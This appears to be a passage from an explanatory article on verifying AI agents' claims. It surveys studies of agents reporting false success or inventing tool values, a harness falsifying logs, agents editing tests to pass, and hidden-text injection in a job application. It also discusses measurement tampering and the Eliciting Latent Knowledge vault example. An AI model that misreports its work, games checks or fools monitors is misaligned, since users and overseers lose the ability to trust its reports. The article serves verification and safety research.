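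A response counted as dishonest if it presented a value without warning that it might be unreliable, or refused for a made-up reason, such as a nonexistent privacy policy. With a typical instruction to base answers on what the tool returned, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash model was dishonest 14.1% of the time. Without that instruction, the rate was 10.2%. The kind of failure affected the rate much more than the instruction did.

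| What the tool returned | Did it report an error? | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | Yes | 0% |
| A timeout | Yes | 0% |
| A response cut off before the value | No | 3.5% |
| An empty result | No | 8.1% |
| Data without the necessary field | No | 14.0% |
| Outdated or expired data | No | 18.6% |
| Corrupted text | No | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | No | 45.3% |

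Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when a model repeats the unusable text, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!" A customer can see from such a reply that something has gone wrong. The 45.3% for redacted values may include many of these replies, so it isn't the rate at which models invent convincing values.

The best remedy required the model to begin its answer with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". It reduced dishonest responses from 97 of the 688 (14.1%) to six (0.87%). Telling the model to verify the tool's result, without giving it a standard way to report failure, reduced them only to between 4.5% and 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs an approved alternative to answering. They also checked nine widely used frameworks for building agents and found that none of the supplied prompts included instructions for handling a tool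 failure. With three of these prompts, the status line also reduced dishonest responses, but only to between 3.6% and 6.1%.

The instruction also lists what counts as failure, including errors, empty results, redacted values and unreadable text. Most of the faults in the test are on this list, so the model may do worse on unlisted faults. The status line was tried only with Gemini 2.5 Flash, although three other models showed a similar problem without it. Because every tool call in the test failed, a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly.

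An independent study supports the main result with more models, though it shares the last of these weaknesses. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed six models a user's request and the record of a failed tool call, then had people mark 3,600 replies. One set of instructions called only for an accurate and helpful answer, another prohibited unsupported claims, and the most structured set required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

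| Instructions | False success | Invented details | Useful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The general warning helped some models far more than others, as did Guo and colleagues' instruction to agents not to guess. It cut the false success rate from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. With the four fields, no model's rate exceeded 2%. The people marking the replies could usually have recognised the four-field format, which may have influenced their marking, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

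When models could see that a tool had failed, Zhu and colleagues found many false reports, while Sethi and colleagues found none under their typical instruction. Pressure from the user probably explains much of the difference. Among the first three models Zhu and colleagues tested, false success was close to zero when the request was neutral but reached 85% in tasks where the user demanded a choice between fixed options. A required status gives the model a place to report the failure even when the user's request doesn't allow for one.

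A status line can't help much if the model has no reason to suspect a failure, as when a tool returns half a table of genuine figures and nothing shows that rows are missing. Kaynar and colleagues' instruction against unsupported values did not reduce fabrication in that case, and none of the faults Sethi and colleagues used was quite like it. Sethi and colleagues suggest having software mark redacted or empty results as errors before the model sees them. They haven't tested this, but it fits their finding that the model was honest about labelled errors. For the half table, the tool would also have to report how many rows it should have returned.

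## What users can check for themselves

A traveller who doubts that a chatbot booked their flight can look for the reservation on the airline's website. But someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a pension may not learn for decades whether it was good. These cases differ in *verifiability*, meaning how easily and how soon a user can check a claim by means the system doesn't control.

| When the user can check | Example | Where to look | What the check can miss |
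|---|---|---|---|
| At once | A flight booking | The airline's own website | A wrong date or name, if the user only glances at it |
| With labour or expertise | References, code, data analysis | The papers, the running program, the original data | Whatever the user didn't read or test |
| Only later | Advice about money, health or a purchase | What happens afterwards | How a different choice would have turned out |
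| Perhaps never | A companion's claim to have missed the user | No agreed evidence of feelings | The feeling itself |

The ranking depends partly on the user. A programmer may need ten minutes to check code that a shop owner couldn't check at all. It also depends on the company, because customers who can reach their accounts only through a chatbot lose an easy way to check what it did.

### Who wrote the evidence?

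A check is useful only if the user would see something different when the claim is false. Suppose an agent makes 95 real bookings and five false ones, and adds a calendar entry for all 100. A traveller who finds the entry has a 95% chance of having a real booking, the same as before they looked. The airline's records would be a better check because they would show only the 95 real bookings. An invented ticket number or a file the agent wrote and passed off as a download, as in Guo and colleagues' tests, is no better evidence than the calendar entry.

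*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proposes that anyone making a claim about an agent should name the records that would settle it and who writes each one. In an invented teaching case, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat before one email went out. The mail gateway, which the agent doesn't control, shows that the email was delivered. But the server that issues approvals has no approval for it, so the claim is false under the firm's own policy. For another email, the server's records were lost in a data migration, so nobody can tell whether the agent had approval.

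An ordinary user can check an agent's claim without relying on the agent, for example by typing in the airline's web address instead of following the agent's link, or by calling the restaurant. False success was rare in the one domain where Advani's simulated customers could check independently. Outside records are also incomplete, so an airline can confirm that a seat exists but not that it was the cheapest one available.

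### When the raw output is misleading

Software can show the tools' raw output beside the agent's summary, so a user sees "payment declined" next to "booked". This works if the output is accurate and complete. It doesn't help when a tool returns half a table that looks complete, and even a standard success code can be wrong.

Many command-line programs ask a question before they act, such as whether to delete a file. The software running an agent often closes the program's input, so no answer can arrive. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 156 such commands with the input closed. In 18 cases, the program skipped the requested action and still returned 0, the code that conventionally means success. One was a delete command that left the files in place. In 12 other cases, the program went ahead without the confirmation it normally requires.

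Comparing the agent's "done" with the code 0 would not reveal the problem to a user, because the two agree. Yang and colleagues therefore built software that keeps the input open, detects from the operating system when a program is waiting for an answer to a question, and reports this to the agent. On tasks built around such questions, false claims of success across five models fell from 34 to 9. The software detected 85% of the waits they tested, so some unanswered questions would still go unnoticed.

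### Signed receipts

A receipt for a tool call is a record that the model can't forge. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that works in four steps:

1. The model asks for a tool call, and separate software carries it out.
2. That software stores the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
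3. The model writes its answer and names the receipt behind each claim.
4. A checking program compares the claims with the receipts.

If the email tool returned three messages from Alice and the model reports five, the checker finds the mismatch. If the model cites a search that never ran, the search has no receipt.

Basu tested the system on 1,200 answers with planted errors and 600 without. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls but only 78.4% of invented sources, and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. The paper also gives an overall detection rate of 91%, which is hard to reconcile with the 87% average across its six equally common types of error. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the ones agents make on their own.

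A valid receipt shows that a tool ran and what it returned. It doesn't show that the agent chose the right tool, that the tool's data was correct, or that the summary is fair. Receipts protect users from things the model makes up, but users must still trust the company. The signing method uses the same key to make and check signatures, so a company that holds the key could forge receipts.

Genuine evidence can also be attached to the wrong claim. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, describe a system that links each claim's exact wording to the passage it cites, the version of the source, and the steps that led to the answer. They tested it by swapping parts between records, such as moving a claim from one answer to another. The system detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps of various kinds. When a citation and a log were each valid but stored separately, checks caught only 18%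 of the swapped claims.

A link to a passage doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. In 16 trials, Hu and colleagues altered the text to fool a simple test that looks for shared words, and the test accepted all 16. As with automated citation checking, a person or a program still has to read the source.

### A log needs a second writer

Hu and colleagues assume that the software recording the run does so accurately. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. An agent's *harness*, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, usually writes the log as well. Dai and colleagues made one harness falsify the logs of 28 runs, either by leaving out a model reply or by adding a sentence the model never wrote. The harness also sealed each log with a chain of digital fingerprints designed to reveal later changes. All 28 logs passed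 the fingerprint check because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

Logs can be misleading even when nobody has sabotaged them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs had this or a similar gap.

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second log, kept by software that the harness can't alter. It records the traffic to and from the model, the programs that run and the files that change. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 altered records, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. The researchers set the comparison rules before those runs began. In a later test, a model that knew the rules got false entries past the comparison by reusing genuine sentences, until the researchers fixed this weakness.

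The operator of the second log could still rewrite it. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes a standard called *agent nonrepudiation*, which would require a record that neither the agent nor its operator could later alter or deny without detection. Dai and colleagues came close to meeting it by retrieving the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, which all matched their log. But none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework, so few users can get one today.

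### Tests and second opinions

People who ask an AI agent to write code can write their own tests. This works best if they keep some of the tests where the agent can't see or edit them, because an agent with access might change a test or write code that handles only the tested cases. Someone who needs a program to sort customer records could hold back a file with duplicate names and missing dates, and try the program on it only after the agent reports that it has finished. The test can still miss a fault that the person who wrote it didn't think of.

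Asking another AI system is easier, but the answer depends on what information that system has. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked three models whether the logs had been altered. The most careful model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered logs.

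Advani's LLM judges had similar trouble when they read an agent's confident account of its own work. A second system is more useful if it can query the database or open the cited paper itself, preferably before it sees the first system's conclusion. It may still miss the same errors as the first system, particularly if both come from the same company.

### How much checking is worthwhile

The two calculations below are the author's own examples, with invented figures. Checking is worthwhile when

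*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the report is false, *L* is the loss the check would prevent and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose an agent reports that it has booked a flight, and a false report would cost the traveller an extra $900 for a last-minute fare and a wasted hotel night. Looking up the reservation takes two minutes, which the traveller values at $1. If 1% of such reports are false, the expected loss from not checking is $9, so the check is well worth making. It is worthwhile as long as more than one report in 900 is false.

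This assumes the check would reveal the problem in time. If the check catches half of false bookings, the break-even point rises to one in 450. A glance at a calendar that the agent filled in catches none, so it isn't worth even a few seconds. A check at the departure gate reveals the problem too late to prevent most of the loss.

References take longer. Suppose a report cites 40 papers, four of them invented, and looking up each one takes three minutes. Checking all 40 would take two hours, so the reader picks ten at random. The chance of missing all four invented papers is

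36/40 × 35/39 × … × 27/31 ≈ 0.30.

If four of 40 cited papers were invented, a reader who checked ten at random would find none of the invented ones about 30% of the time. Checking 20 would cut that to about 5%. If only one paper were invented, a reader who checked ten would miss it 75% of the time.

A sample with no invented papers is therefore weak evidence that the whole list is sound, but finding even one is a good reason to check the rest. The calculation also assumes a random sample, which the first ten entries may not be if the model began with the papers it could cite most reliably. A reader who cares about one conclusion should look up the references behind it, whatever the sample shows.

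### Whether people check

People don't always check a chatbot's answers, even when checking is easy. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. A button opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked regardless of the question, while others trusted the chatbot by default. Their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, predicted checking better than anything about the answers did.

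A friendlier chatbot led people to agree more often with its wrong answers. The chatbots linked to their sources, but the linked pages made up only about 1% of the non-AI pages people visited. Using other AI tools predicted more accurate answers, while ordinary web search did not. That may be because the researchers had picked wrong answers that often appeared in search results. Participants also had little reason to work hard, because the bonus was only 10p a question.

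In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people working with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, hidden text in a job application manipulated the agent's ranking of candidates. In another, a travel agent inflated one company's price to favour a competitor. Three-quarters of the participants had said beforehand that they often check AI output.

| Warning | Noticed anything odd | Correctly identified the problem |
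|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% | 17.2% |

Some participants stopped checking after an agent had been right a few times. One said, "I only checked the first few things if they matched". Alerts helped most when the problem was easy to verify. They raised detection from about 10% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 8% to 15% when people had to compare travel options. Some people who missed the problem trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, which they took as a sign of a careful product.

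These agents were serving an attacker, so the percentages don't measure how often people notice a false "booked" message when no attacker is involved. Every task contained an attack, so we also don't know how many people would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, which makes the exact figures less certain. A real product would also have to detect suspicious output before it could interrupt anyone.

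Giving people more to read may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies in which employees of a technology company reviewed a web-browsing agent's work. One participant, ordering a pizza and side dishes, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. In another task, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price, and in six of twelve attempts it gave an estimate instead. Only three of those six users noticed.

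The researchers then built a clearer display that listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with ticks beside the requirements the agent appeared to have met. Twelve people judged answers correctly 77% of the time with this display and 73% with the original, a difference too small to mean much in a study this size. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the original. Ticks based on the agent's own account can make a mistake look as though someone has already checked it.

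*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar problem with explanations. Participants used the full text, selected passages or an AI-written explanation to check data that an AI had extracted from documents. The explanations made checking fast, but people who read them were less likely to detect errors. A product meant to help users catch mistakes should therefore take them straight to the airline's record or the relevant passage, and interrupt them only when a mistake would be serious.

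### A vault whose camera can be fooled

All these methods depend on some evidence that the system hasn't corrupted. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, considers a case where there may be none. An AI operates a vault that protects a diamond, and its owners watch through a camera. They train the AI to choose actions that lead to footage they approve of. The AI could place a screen showing the diamond in front of the lens, and the footage would look perfect even if a thief had taken the diamond.

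The simulated robot hand exploited a camera in a similar way. The vault's owners could add more cameras or a weight sensor, but a capable enough AI might fool those too. So the three researchers asked whether people could get the truth from the AI itself, since an AI that predicts the effects of its actions may have information about the diamond that the footage doesn't show.

When people train the AI to answer "Is the diamond still there?", they can mark its answers only in cases where they know the truth. In those cases, an AI that reports what it has worked out about the diamond gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person would conclude from the footage, so both get full marks. Their answers differ only when the footage is misleading, which is when the owners need help. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers many ways to favour the honest answer and describes how each could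 fail in the worst case.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) describes experiments with language models on a version of this problem. *Measurement tampering* means manipulating measurements so that an outcome appears to have happened when it hasn't. The experiments used four sets of text examples, with several measurements meant to show whether an outcome had occurred. The task was to distinguish real successes from tampered ones when every measurement looked good. Some methods beat simple baselines on most of the sets, but none separated the cases perfectly.

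The benchmark's creators suggested training an AI system directly on such tasks as a next step. That would be a harder test, because a detector that works on fixed examples may fail against a system rewarded in training for getting past it. A traveller can check a flight much more easily, as long as the airline keeps its own passenger list and the agent can't edit it.
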